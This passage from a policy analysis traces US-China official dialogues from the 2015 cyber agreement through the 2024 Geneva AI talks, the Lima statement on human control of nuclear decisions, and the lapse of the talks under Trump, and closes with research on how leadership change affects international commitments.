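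Obama and Xi announced an agreement on 25 September 2015 that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The ban applied to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". It therefore did not cover ordinary espionage for national security, and a government accused of theft could dispute both what it had known and what it had intended.

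The rest of the agreement concerned cooperation:

- Each side would respond promptly to requests for information and help concerning malicious cyber activity.
- As far as national laws and international obligations allowed, each would help to investigate cybercrimes, collect electronic evidence and curb malicious activity coming from its territory. Each would also report back on the results, as appropriate.
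- Both would promote norms of state behaviour in cyberspace, and a group of senior experts would continue that discussion.
- Ministers would lead a dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline for problems that arose in handling requests.

The American and Chinese texts match almost word for word. Under both, the US attorney general and secretary of homeland security would co-chair the dialogue, while China would appoint an official of ministerial rank and include its public security, state security and justice ministries and its internet regulator. The first meeting was due by the end of 2015, with two a year after that.

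Attorney General Loretta Lynch, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson and China's minister of public security, Guo Shengkun, met in Washington on 1 December 2015. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), they agreed on guidelines for what a request for help should contain and how quickly the other side should answer. In April 2016, officials held a joint exercise to practice handling cyber incidents.

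The second round took place in Beijing on 14 June 2016. The Diplomat (2016) reported that Lynch and Johnson had stayed at home after a mass shooting in Florida, so Suzanne Spaulding, an under secretary of homeland security, chaired for the American side. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Summary of Outcomes* (2016) records agreement on the hotline's scope, objectives and procedures, and a plan to test it before September. At the third round, on 7 December 2016, both sides welcomed the hotline's launch, more than fourteen months after the presidents had promised it. They also planned to keep a joint status report on individual cases, so that each side could see what the other had done about its requests.

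The dialogue did well on most of the durability test's standards. Both governments had published the same commitment and named the responsible ministries, and officials had met three times on schedule without the presidents. The hotline had a written work plan, although neither government has described a serious incident in which it made a difference. But the pace was already slowing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) recommends one meeting a year, half the number the presidents had promised.

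### Did the theft stop?

The best public data came from FireEye, an American security company. Its report *Redline Drawn* (June 2016) reviewed 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating in China or serving Chinese state interests. The data covered early 2013 to mid-2016 and came from the company's investigations of break-ins, its monitoring service and its detection products. FireEye counted 262 network compromises, defined as cases in which an intruder had entered a network from outside. Of these, 182 affected American organizations and 80 affected organizations elsewhere.

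The number of intrusions FireEye counted fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The monthly figures cover active compromises, so a long intrusion probably counts in several months, and the figures cannot be added up to reach 262. FireEye could also see only what its customers' networks and its own investigations revealed, but a drop that large is hard to explain by the makeup of its customer list.

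The cause of the decline in Chinese economic cyber-espionage is less clear. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its pledge. But FireEye's analysts found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Activity dropped again shortly before Xi's visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment. The analysts attributed the overall decline to Xi's reorganization of the military and campaign against corruption, to public exposure of Chinese hacking units, and to American pressure, including the 2014 indictments.

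Segal and Laskai give a more suspicious explanation. They suggest that China was already moving espionage from the army's conspicuous hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security, and that the agreement let Beijing take diplomatic credit for the change. If so, the number of intrusions Americans detected would have fallen more than the actual number. Segal and Laskai also consider that China may have restrained itself for a time, then resumed when the Trump administration's tariffs and restrictions on Chinese technology companies left it with little to gain from restraint. Chinese hacking had risen in Southeast Asia while it fell in the United States, which fits restraint for diplomatic reasons.

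In 2018, American officials accused China of breaking the 2015 agreement. In March, the US trade representative found, in an investigation that became the basis for new tariffs, that China was continuing a policy of using cyber intrusions to obtain American companies' trade secrets (The Strategist). The Australian Strategic Policy Institute concluded that year that China was clearly or probably in breach of its agreements with the United States, Germany and Australia (Segal). In November, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of its agreement with the United States, but added that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since it was made (Reuters).

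In December 2018 the Justice Department charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong with hacking companies that manage other firms' computer systems. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein linked them to the Ministry of State Security and said the alleged activity violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the accusations, and the charges have never come to trial.

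The wording of the promise made such disputes hard to settle. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) described ambiguities in what it covered. Navigation technology, for example, is useful to both an air force and an airliner manufacturer, and an outsider who sees hackers copy the files usually cannot tell who will receive them. In the dialogue, the two sides reviewed how quickly each answered the other's requests, but they had no agreed way to decide whether a theft had broken the central promise.

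### From Obama to Trump

The largest US-China forum, the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, did not outlast Obama's presidency. From 2009 it brought the US secretaries of state and the treasury together with senior Chinese officials once a year. They led large delegations that covered subjects from exchange rates to wildlife trafficking. The eighth and last round took place in Beijing in June 2016. Donald Trump and Xi replaced the forum with four new dialogues when they first met, at Mar-a-Lago in Florida in April 2017. Only the dialogue on diplomacy and security held a second round.

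The cyber talks became part of the new Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, which USITO's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue Held* describes as a continuation and expansion of the 2015 arrangement. The dialogue met on 4 October 2017. Attorney General Jeff Sessions and the acting secretary of homeland security, Elaine Duke, led the US side, and Guo Shengkun led the Chinese side, as he had at all three earlier rounds.

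Most of the substance of the Obama-era rounds carried over. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*, both governments repeated the promise on commercial theft, agreed to maintain the hotline and confirmed that the documents from the earlier rounds remained valid. But the agenda now also covered deportations, narcotics and fugitives, and the outcomes no longer mentioned the senior experts group on norms.

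Both sides hoped to hold another round in 2018, but neither government announced one. By July, the State Department told reporters only that it was "monitoring" China's compliance and might pursue further dialogue (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). The first large American tariffs on Chinese goods had taken effect three days before Mitchell's report.

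The cyber dialogue survived the change of US administration in 2017. The new administration kept the dialogue's commitments, renamed it and held one meeting. The dialogue stopped during the trade dispute that followed, when Washington was citing Chinese hacking as a reason for tariffs and had less use for a forum that assumed China was cooperating. Anyone assessing the dialogue in October 2017 would have concluded that it had survived, because it did not stop until a few months later.

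### Suspension as a political signal

US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022 despite repeated warnings from Beijing, which claims the island as its territory. China began military exercises in six zones around Taiwan, and on 5 August its foreign ministry announced eight measures against channels with the United States. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), whose full list CGTN (2022) also carried, used "cancelled" for military meetings and "suspended" for civilian cooperation.

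| Channel | August 2022 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between theatre commanders | Cancelled | Presidents agreed to resume them in November 2023; commanders spoke in September 2024 |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Cancelled | Presidents agreed to resume them in November 2023; officials met in January 2024 |
| Maritime agreement meetings | Cancelled | Presidents agreed to resume them in November 2023; officers met in April 2024 |
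| Return of illegal immigrants | Suspended | Large deportation flight to China in mid-2024 |
| Legal assistance in criminal matters | Suspended | Not in the November 2023 announcement; no clear public restart |
| Work against transnational crime | Suspended | Partial; the responsible ministers met in February 2024 |
| Counternarcotics | Suspended | Presidents agreed to resume it in November 2023; a working group met in January 2024 |
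| Climate talks | Suspended | Presidents agreed to resume them in November 2022 |

Suspending a channel is an attractive way to protest because it is public and immediate, costs less than sanctions, risks less than a military move, and a government can reverse it without admitting a mistake. It hurts more if the other side values the channel, and China's list included subjects that mattered greatly to Washington, such as climate change and the trade in chemicals used to make fentanyl. In China Daily, a defence ministry spokesman, Senior Colonel Wu Qian, defended the military cancellations as a "necessary warning" to the United States and Taiwan.

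Washington has also restricted military contacts to protest Chinese actions. China took part in the US-led RIMPAC naval exercise in 2014 and 2016, but in 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to that year's exercise because of Chinese weapons on disputed islands in the South China Sea.

The defence telephone link was not on the 2022 list, but China declined to use it the following February. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was for spying, and Beijing said it was a civilian craft blown off course. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reported that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called Beijing on the special line to discuss it and got no answer. China's defence ministry later said it had declined the call because the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere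 for a conversation. The equipment worked, and the two countries' senior diplomats met in Munich two weeks later.

President Joe Biden and Xi restored the military talks when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, fifteen months after the cancellations. The maritime agreement had remained in force throughout, but the officers responsible for it could not schedule a meeting until the presidents allowed it. Any arrangement copied from it, such as the one Godek and Elmgren propose for AI, would have the same weakness.

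### Should crisis channels be exempt from politics?

American officials argue that governments should keep crisis channels open during other disputes, because they matter most when relations are worst. At a security conference in Singapore in June 2023, after China's defence minister had refused to meet him, Austin said that dialogue was a necessity and not a reward. After the balloon incident, Tiehlin Yen of the Taiwan Center for Security Studies likewise told the Associated Press that dialogue was necessary for regional security. He also called America "very nationalistic these days", and noted that Austin had been in the Philippines announcing a larger American military presence in the week the balloon flew over the United States.

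Chinese officials reply that a reliable channel can make risky American operations feel safe, and they see no reason to help provide something that may encourage those operations. Michael Green, who advised the White House on Asia under George W. Bush, told The Christian Science Monitor that the Chinese military "has never been interested in these channels". In his account, the Chinese are wary of steps that could normalize what they regard as provocation. If they answered every call about a surveillance flight, the flights would begin to look like routine business that the two militaries manage together, whereas China would prefer them to stop.

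This argument makes sense for a country whose rival operates near its coast, but it assumes that uncertainty restrains the United States. There is little sign that it does. American surveillance flights resumed within weeks of the 2001 collision and continued after the 2022 cancellations. The lack of communication may have made the flights more dangerous for both countries without making them less frequent.

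The American Foreign Policy Council argues that Washington misread the 2001 collision as a shortage of communication lines, when a line already existed and nobody answered it. American officials spent much of the next fourteen years negotiating a second line and a crisis annex, and nobody answered that line in 2023 either. Better equipment could not change how Beijing judged the value of a call. Chinese officers may also lack the authority to speak in a crisis until the party leadership has settled its position, in which case even a government that wanted to talk would probably be slow to answer.

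## The Biden-Xi talks on AI, 2023-2024

The November 2023 meeting in Woodside, near San Francisco, which restored the military talks, also produced the first promise of official US-China talks on AI. American officials call it the Woodside summit, and Chinese officials call it the San Francisco meeting. The two governments described the AI promise differently. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* quotes the White House readout, in which the presidents "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. Xinhua, China's official news agency, listed a government dialogue on AI among the areas where the leaders had agreed to cooperate more, but did not specify what the dialogue would cover.

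Days before the summit, the South China Morning Post reported that the presidents would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons such as drones and out of the control of nuclear warheads. They announced no such pledge. According to CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), the summit ended without a concrete AI agreement "despite rumors of one", and by late April 2024 the two sides had made little progress in defining the working group they had promised.

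### Advice before the talks

Specialists in Washington mostly advised the two governments to choose a few subjects and stick to them. Brookings pointed out that "AI" in US-China discussions could mean anything from self-driving cars to face-swapping apps, so talks on "AI" in general would settle nothing. It put military uses first. Neither military would give up the AI it already relied on in aircraft autopilots, targeting and intelligence analysis, but the two sides could work towards shared expectations about how thoroughly to test such systems before fielding them. For an early success, Brookings proposed a common understanding that only humans can make nuclear launch decisions. For civilian AI, it suggested standards for sharing climate and health data, and compatible ways of labelling AI-generated content.

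CNAS preferred that the talks start with civilian systems. It argued that testing, safety and transparency standards affected far more civilian than military users, and that officials would speak more candidly if security matters were excluded. The two countries could start from the Bletchley Declaration, which both had signed at Britain's AI safety summit that November.

Brookings and CNAS both warned about complaints. Brookings feared "another forum for ritual airing of grievances" if China used the talks to contest export controls on chips, or if the United States used them to condemn Chinese surveillance. CNAS thought the two sides could not entirely avoid these subjects and advised moving past them quickly. CNAS was more realistic, since each delegation had to show its own government that it had raised them.

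### The Geneva meeting

The two governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after the summit. Before the meeting, American officials tried to lower expectations. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024) reports that they were not seeking a joint statement or any particular deliverable, and did not intend to cooperate with China on frontier research. They wanted to compare views on the risks of advanced AI, each country's domestic approach and the role of international governance. They would not say whether nuclear command would come up. Election interference was not specifically on the agenda, and US policies on protecting technology were "not up for negotiation". An official told Radio Free Asia that the outcome would influence later rounds.

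China's published agenda was looser. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the two sides would discuss the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". That last phrase left room for export controls, which Washington was willing to hear about but not to negotiate.

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) is the American readout. Geopolitechs translated the Chinese readout. The Chinese government's website carried a similar account, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

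| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Own delegation's leaders | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs |
| Others in own delegation | Officials from the White House, State Department and Commerce Department | Science and technology ministry, industry and information technology ministry, economic planning commission, internet regulator, Communist Party foreign affairs office |
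| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| International governance | Build global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Give the United Nations the leading role and form a widely accepted framework and standards |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China) | US restrictions on China in the field of AI |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

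Washington accused China of misusing AI, and China objected to US restrictions, but each government published only its own complaint. Geopolitechs and PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* translate the Chinese wording as "restrictions and pressure", while CGTN has the harsher "restrictions and repression".

Beijing meant the complaint seriously. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* explains that many Chinese experts regarded the risks Washington wanted to discuss as abstract or distant, whereas chip controls were already harming Chinese companies. Some suspected that the United States was using talk of safety to keep China in second place. An agenda that separated AI risks from export controls therefore seemed one-sided to Beijing, though Washington saw it as neutral. The American position also had a logic, since offering to relax chip controls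 in return for safety commitments would have given China a reason to withhold cooperation on safety until it received chips.

Neither side announced a date for another meeting. Helen Toner, an AI policy analyst at Georgetown University, said the real test of the talks would be whether they continued, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. The first round left little for a second to build on, since it produced no joint text or working group and neither government had named a permanent contact.

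### Who led the delegations

Critics often describe the Chinese delegation in Geneva as non-technical, mainly because of who led it. Yang's department manages relations with the United States, Canada and several Pacific countries, while Chhabra and Center both worked on technology policy. Project Syndicate attributes the choice of Yang to a "politics first" approach, in which party leaders would not leave international talks on AI to technical experts or company executives. On this account, China saw the Geneva talks as primarily about relations with the United States and secondarily about AI. Geopolitechs takes a similar view in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, comparing the dialogue to earlier climate talks, which dealt with a technical problem and also helped steady the wider relationship.

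Brookings argued in July 2026 that the mismatch had pulled the discussion towards politics and trade. This is plausible, but Yang's delegation also included the internet regulator, which writes China's binding rules on public-facing AI, and two ministries that deal with technology. Better-matched delegation leaders probably would not have kept export controls out of the talks either, since China's objection to them came from the top of its government. Brookings also describes the meeting as focused on military applications, but neither readout mentions them or lists a defence ministry. China-US Focus suggested that future rounds might include defence departments and more senior officials.

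Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* criticizes both delegations, arguing that each government relied on generalists from its diplomatic and security staff and that neither gave the lead to an institution with both the ability to test frontier models and authority over them. The American readout lists the Commerce Department, which housed the US AI Safety Institute, but does not indicate whether anyone from the institute attended. Brookings and the Asia Society differ partly over what counts as technical. Chhabra and Center knew technology policy well, but measuring what a model can do is a different skill.

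The Asia Society also notes that neither side put its arms control specialists in charge of the talks. These specialists worked in the State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability and the Chinese foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control. They were used to defining dangerous activities and arguing about verification, but were less suited to commercial AI products, whose risks and value lie largely outside the military. The two offices also already had their own channel, which soon ran into trouble.

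### The suspension of arms-control talks

Mallory Stewart, the head of the State Department's arms-control bureau, met her Chinese counterpart, Sun Xiaobo, in Washington on 6 November 2023, nine days before the California summit. It was the first such meeting in almost five years. American officials wanted to discuss practical ways to reduce nuclear risk and hoped for a second round of talks.

On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it had suspended discussions on a new round of arms control talks. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, blamed repeated American arms sales to Taiwan and said the United States was entirely responsible. Matthew Miller, the State Department's spokesman, replied that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued.

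Beijing had also suspended talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, but this time it did not publicly suspend the AI dialogue. One explanation is that the AI talks belonged to a different department and had a different label, so China could punish Washington by suspending the arms control talks alone. Beijing may also have considered the AI talks more useful. China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States and has long resisted talks that might expose or limit them, whereas a dialogue on AI presented China as an equal in a leading technology. The public record does not show which reason mattered more, and keeping the two sets of talks separate would do little to protect the AI talks in a dispute that Beijing regarded as more serious.

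### Cooperation at the UN and a missing second round

The two countries had more success at the United Nations, where each backed a resolution that the other had drafted. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. US officials told Breaking Defense that they had "negotiated very hard" with China over its text. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. According to Project Syndicate, the resolution focuses on developing countries and on a "non-discriminatory" environment for AI, a phrase that fits China's complaints about technology restrictions.

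The two General Assembly resolutions were not binding and called for little action by Washington or Beijing. Each government still chose to sponsor its rival's resolution when it could have let the text pass without sponsoring it. The exchange also showed that American and Chinese diplomats could negotiate wording on AI when they had a draft and a deadline, neither of which they had at the Geneva meeting.

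China mentioned a second round of AI talks after National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan's visit in late August 2024, but the two governments never published a date. The visit came six weeks after China suspended the arms-control talks. By then, Biden had dropped out of the presidential race and had less than five months left in office. A week after the Geneva meeting, RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, had warned that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. The second round never took place, and the channel lapsed after the change of president.

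### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won the US election. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...". Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the two countries' readouts side by side. In English, China's version of the sentence is identical except that it has "stressed" instead of "affirmed" and "Presidents" instead of "leaders".

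The sentence on nuclear weapons is the only restriction on the use of AI that both governments published. The American readout also says that the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, while the Chinese readout otherwise mentions only international cooperation and promoting AI "for good and for all". The American readout adds that both leaders stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but the Chinese readout has no equivalent sentence.

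Neither version of that sentence contains the words "artificial intelligence". Its connection to AI comes from its position in each readout, within a passage on AI, and from what Sullivan told reporters. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he called the sentence an important statement about the intersection of AI and nuclear doctrine, and the first of its kind by the two countries.

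The statement is a weak commitment. Sullivan said the readout would present it as an agreement, but the published version used the verb "affirmed". The presidents did not sign a text, set a date for further work or name an office to follow it up. Each stated a principle about his own government's conduct. Brookings points out that neither side's restraint depended on the other's, and that the two governments had negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If one government automated a launch decision, it would break its word, but the other would have no procedure for complaining and no obligation to be released from.

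### What the Lima sentence leaves out

The sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is the last step in a longer process. Sensors first detect a possible attack. Software and analysts then judge whether it is real, and staff prepare a list of possible responses with targets before a leader decides. AI could carry out every step but the last without contradicting the statement.

Suppose an AI warning system reports forty incoming missiles, rates the attack as almost certain, recommends one response and leaves the president six minutes to decide. A human would still make the decision, so both governments could say they had kept their word. But the president would have no time to check the report and would probably rely on its assessment.

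A false alarm on 26 September 1983 shows why the steps before a launch decision matter. Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the warning false and reported it as a malfunction. In such a case, the Lima sentence would protect the leader's role in the decision, but it would not require that an officer assess the warning first, as Petrov did.

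Written American policy already went further than the Lima agreement. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. "Informing" plausibly covers the handling of warnings, and "executing" the transmission of orders. The Lima agreement included neither. It also left out conventional weapons, including the autonomous drones that the press had expected the California agreement to cover a year earlier. The two countries did not return to military AI at a summit until 2026.

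Outsiders cannot check whether either government keeps the promise. Satellites can count missile silos and radar can track a test launch, but another country cannot reliably observe what software does in a command system, or whether a person or a program approved a launch order. Inspectors would need access to some of either state's most secret equipment, and what they learned could help an enemy disable it. Even a perfect inspection would soon be out of date, because engineers can change the software after the inspectors leave. Published doctrine, training manuals and commanders' statements offer some indirect evidence, but a government can edit all of these.

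### A first step or a restatement?

Sullivan made a modest case for the statement. He told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He was concerned about the longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and he thought a simple principle was a good place to start.

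Sullivan also had evidence of progress, since the two sides had not reached this agreement in California the year before. One reporter reminded him that China had recently refused to sign a document from a conference in Seoul that the reporter said ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan would not explain what had changed in Beijing. China may have found it easier to make the pledge alongside the United States than to join a text that other countries had written, and the short Lima sentence required little of it.

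Sceptics can answer that the pledge changed nothing in practice. Paul Scharre, an AI expert at CNAS, had told the Associated Press in May that strict human control over nuclear weapons was "a low bar to clear" for an agreement on military AI. The same report, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024), includes his observation that the United States had made its own pledge in 2022. The Lima pledge therefore required nothing new of Washington. China's leadership keeps tight political control over its nuclear forces, and it is hard to imagine the Communist Party delegating their use to a computer.

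Scharre's comparison also supports the opposing view, because he added that China's military had not made the same pledge. Xi's endorsement gave American diplomats a public Chinese position that they could later quote to Beijing. This was a small gain, and it would have been larger if officials had gone on to discuss warning systems or what "human control" requires when a leader has only minutes to decide. In 2026, the Asia Society still counted the Lima sentence as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

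When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not."

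## The change of US president and the gap in official talks, 2025 to spring 2026

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025. American and Chinese officials held no formal meeting on AI risk during the rest of that year or in the first months of 2026. Neither government announced an end to the Geneva dialogue. The dialogue had no scheduled next meeting and no agreed text, so it could lapse without anyone deciding to end it.

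### The offices behind the Geneva meeting

Tarun Chhabra, who had co-led the American delegation in Geneva for the National Security Council, left the White House when Biden's term ended and later joined the AI company Anthropic. His co-leader, Seth Center, had represented the State Department's technology envoy. The envoy's office had opened only in January 2023, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023). Its civil servants stayed on after the inauguration, so for several months the United States still had an office that could have arranged a second round of talks.

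On 11 July 2025 the State Department dismissed more than 1,300 employees as part of a reorganization. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they included all five of the envoy office's civil servants. Some career diplomats remained, but their future was unclear. The department had told Congress that it would close the office and give its work to the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, according to FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated*. But that bureau lost staff on the same day, and the department was dividing up the rest of it.

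Merry Walker, a diplomat who had worked in the envoy's office, told FedScoop that she had seen some logic in merging offices that did similar work. She was surprised that the department also laid off AI teams when the administration called AI a priority. A department spokesperson said that many of the offices had outlived their purpose.

The layoffs made the talks harder to resume, because few people remained who knew what the two sides had discussed. They came fourteen months after the Geneva meeting and almost six months after the inauguration, too late to have caused the lapse. They affected science and technology offices across the department, and there is no sign that they were aimed at the talks with China.

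### AI in the trade talks

The two governments held no official AI talks in 2025, but they had plenty of other contact. After each side raised tariffs steeply that spring, their trade negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur between May and October.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed on a trade truce. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), Xi listed AI among promising areas for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, and said the departments concerned should strengthen their dialogue. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) does not mention AI talks. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed chips,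 but not sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell processors, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025).

The durability test's first standard requires both governments to publish the same commitment, and one government's list of possible subjects does not meet even that. The truce still improved the conditions for AI talks. The United States suspended for one year a rule that extended export controls to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists, and China suspended its new controls on rare earths. The presidents also planned to visit each other's countries, which gave officials meetings to prepare for.

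*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that at Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of the official dialogue. In February, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference.

### The Lima statement under Trump

The Trump administration neither reaffirmed nor publicly disowned the November 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that the two presidents could reaffirm it.

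The best evidence of the administration's attitude is the US vote against a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), concerns AI in the systems that commanders use to control nuclear weapons, and its preamble takes note of the Lima statement. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, including China's.

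The resolution demands much more than the two presidents promised in Lima, so the American vote against it does not necessarily reject that promise. The resolution calls for human control and oversight over the whole system of command, control and communications, not only over the final decision. Britain and France also voted against it, although both had joined the United States in a 2022 pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. According to RSIS, the three governments objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for these systems, and China abstained for similar reasons.

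Washington also opposed the forum. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Has Been Central to the NPT Since the Beginning* (2026) lists a UN role in AI and nuclear issues among the things the administration had made clear it did not want. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that the United States also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024. The American delegation said the broader text risked leading to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". These votes show that the new administration would readily reverse its predecessor's position on a non-binding text, but not what it thought of a promise made directly to China.

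### Four explanations for the lapse

The Asia Society argues that the Geneva channel did not survive the transition mainly because generalists were chosen to run it. This is partly right, because a new president replaces most of the White House staff, so a dialogue led from there loses its leaders on inauguration day. By contrast, the 2015 cyber dialogue, which the Justice and Homeland Security departments ran, met once more under Trump in 2017.

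The US AI Safety Institute survived the change of president. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept testing models, so it could still have hosted a technical dialogue. But it had little protection from politics. According to the Asia Society, the White House pushed out the center's new head, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. According to the same analysis, American officials, including the center's, had not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety researchers at international meetings.

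The restart in May 2026 also counts against this explanation, because Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue when neither country had built the institutions that the Asia Society considers necessary. A lack of technical authority may explain why the Geneva meeting achieved so little, but it did not prevent the two presidents from ordering new talks.

The new administration's priorities explain the timing better. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office, and in February 2025 the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. In April, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) observed that the administration seemed to prefer moving away from multilateral approaches. In July, a White House action plan directed agencies to counter Chinese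 influence in international governance bodies. But a government can reject global rules and still talk to one rival, as this one later decided to do. The administration therefore seems to have given the talks low priority in 2025 rather than opposed them.

There is less evidence that the talks lapsed after January 2025 because China insisted on discussing export controls. China did raise American restrictions in Geneva, but in his Busan remarks Xi did not make relief from chip controls a condition of working together on AI, and the experts who wanted new talks called for them in early 2026 while the main controls were still in place. Beijing may have set conditions in private, particularly in late 2024, when the second round failed to take place.

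The remaining explanation is that the dialogue had produced nothing worth defending. In 2017, by contrast, Trump's officials inherited a cyber hotline and a set of agreed guidelines, and they confirmed both. The lack of results also helps to explain why Biden's officials held no second round in the eight months between the Geneva meeting and the inauguration, even though they wanted the talks. The new administration's priorities cannot explain that gap.

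The most likely account combines the last explanation with the new administration's priorities. The channel had stalled before Biden left, and its thin results made it easy for a government with other interests to neglect. Several kinds of record could confirm or overturn this account:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Staffing without technical authority | Notes from 2024 showing that preparations stalled because neither team could define the risks to discuss |
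| The new administration's priorities | A Chinese proposal for a date in 2025 that Washington declined or ignored |
| Chinese insistence on export controls | An American proposal for a second round that Beijing tied to relief from chip controls |
| Few results to defend | Transition papers that omit the dialogue or recommend dropping it as unproductive |

Neither government has published records of this kind. A later change of president will test the staffing explanation again if technical agencies are running the new dialogue by then.

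### Research on changes of leader

Most new leaders keep their predecessors' commitments, but some break them. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, argue that a change of leader matters most when the new leader depends on different groups in society for support. A prime minister who takes over from a party colleague answers to much the same voters and interest groups, but a general who overthrows a civilian government usually does not, and may gain little from keeping its promises.

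Leeds and her co-authors tested this on military alliances between 1919 and 1989. They recorded whether each change of leader also brought a change in the supporting coalition, and separated alliances that ended because a member violated them from those that expired or served their purpose. They found that a change of coalition made a violation more likely in non-democratic states but had little effect in democracies. They attribute the small effect in democracies to institutions that make it harder for a new leader to change policy abruptly.

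McGillivray and Smith argue in *Punishing the Prince* (2008) that a government that has been cheated refuses to cooperate with the leader who cheated it, but can resume cooperation with the country once that leader falls. This gives leaders whom voters can easily remove a strong reason to keep their word, since the public can restore good relations by replacing them. McGillivray and Smith also found that changes of leader disrupted trade between pairs of states mainly where the leaders were not democratic.

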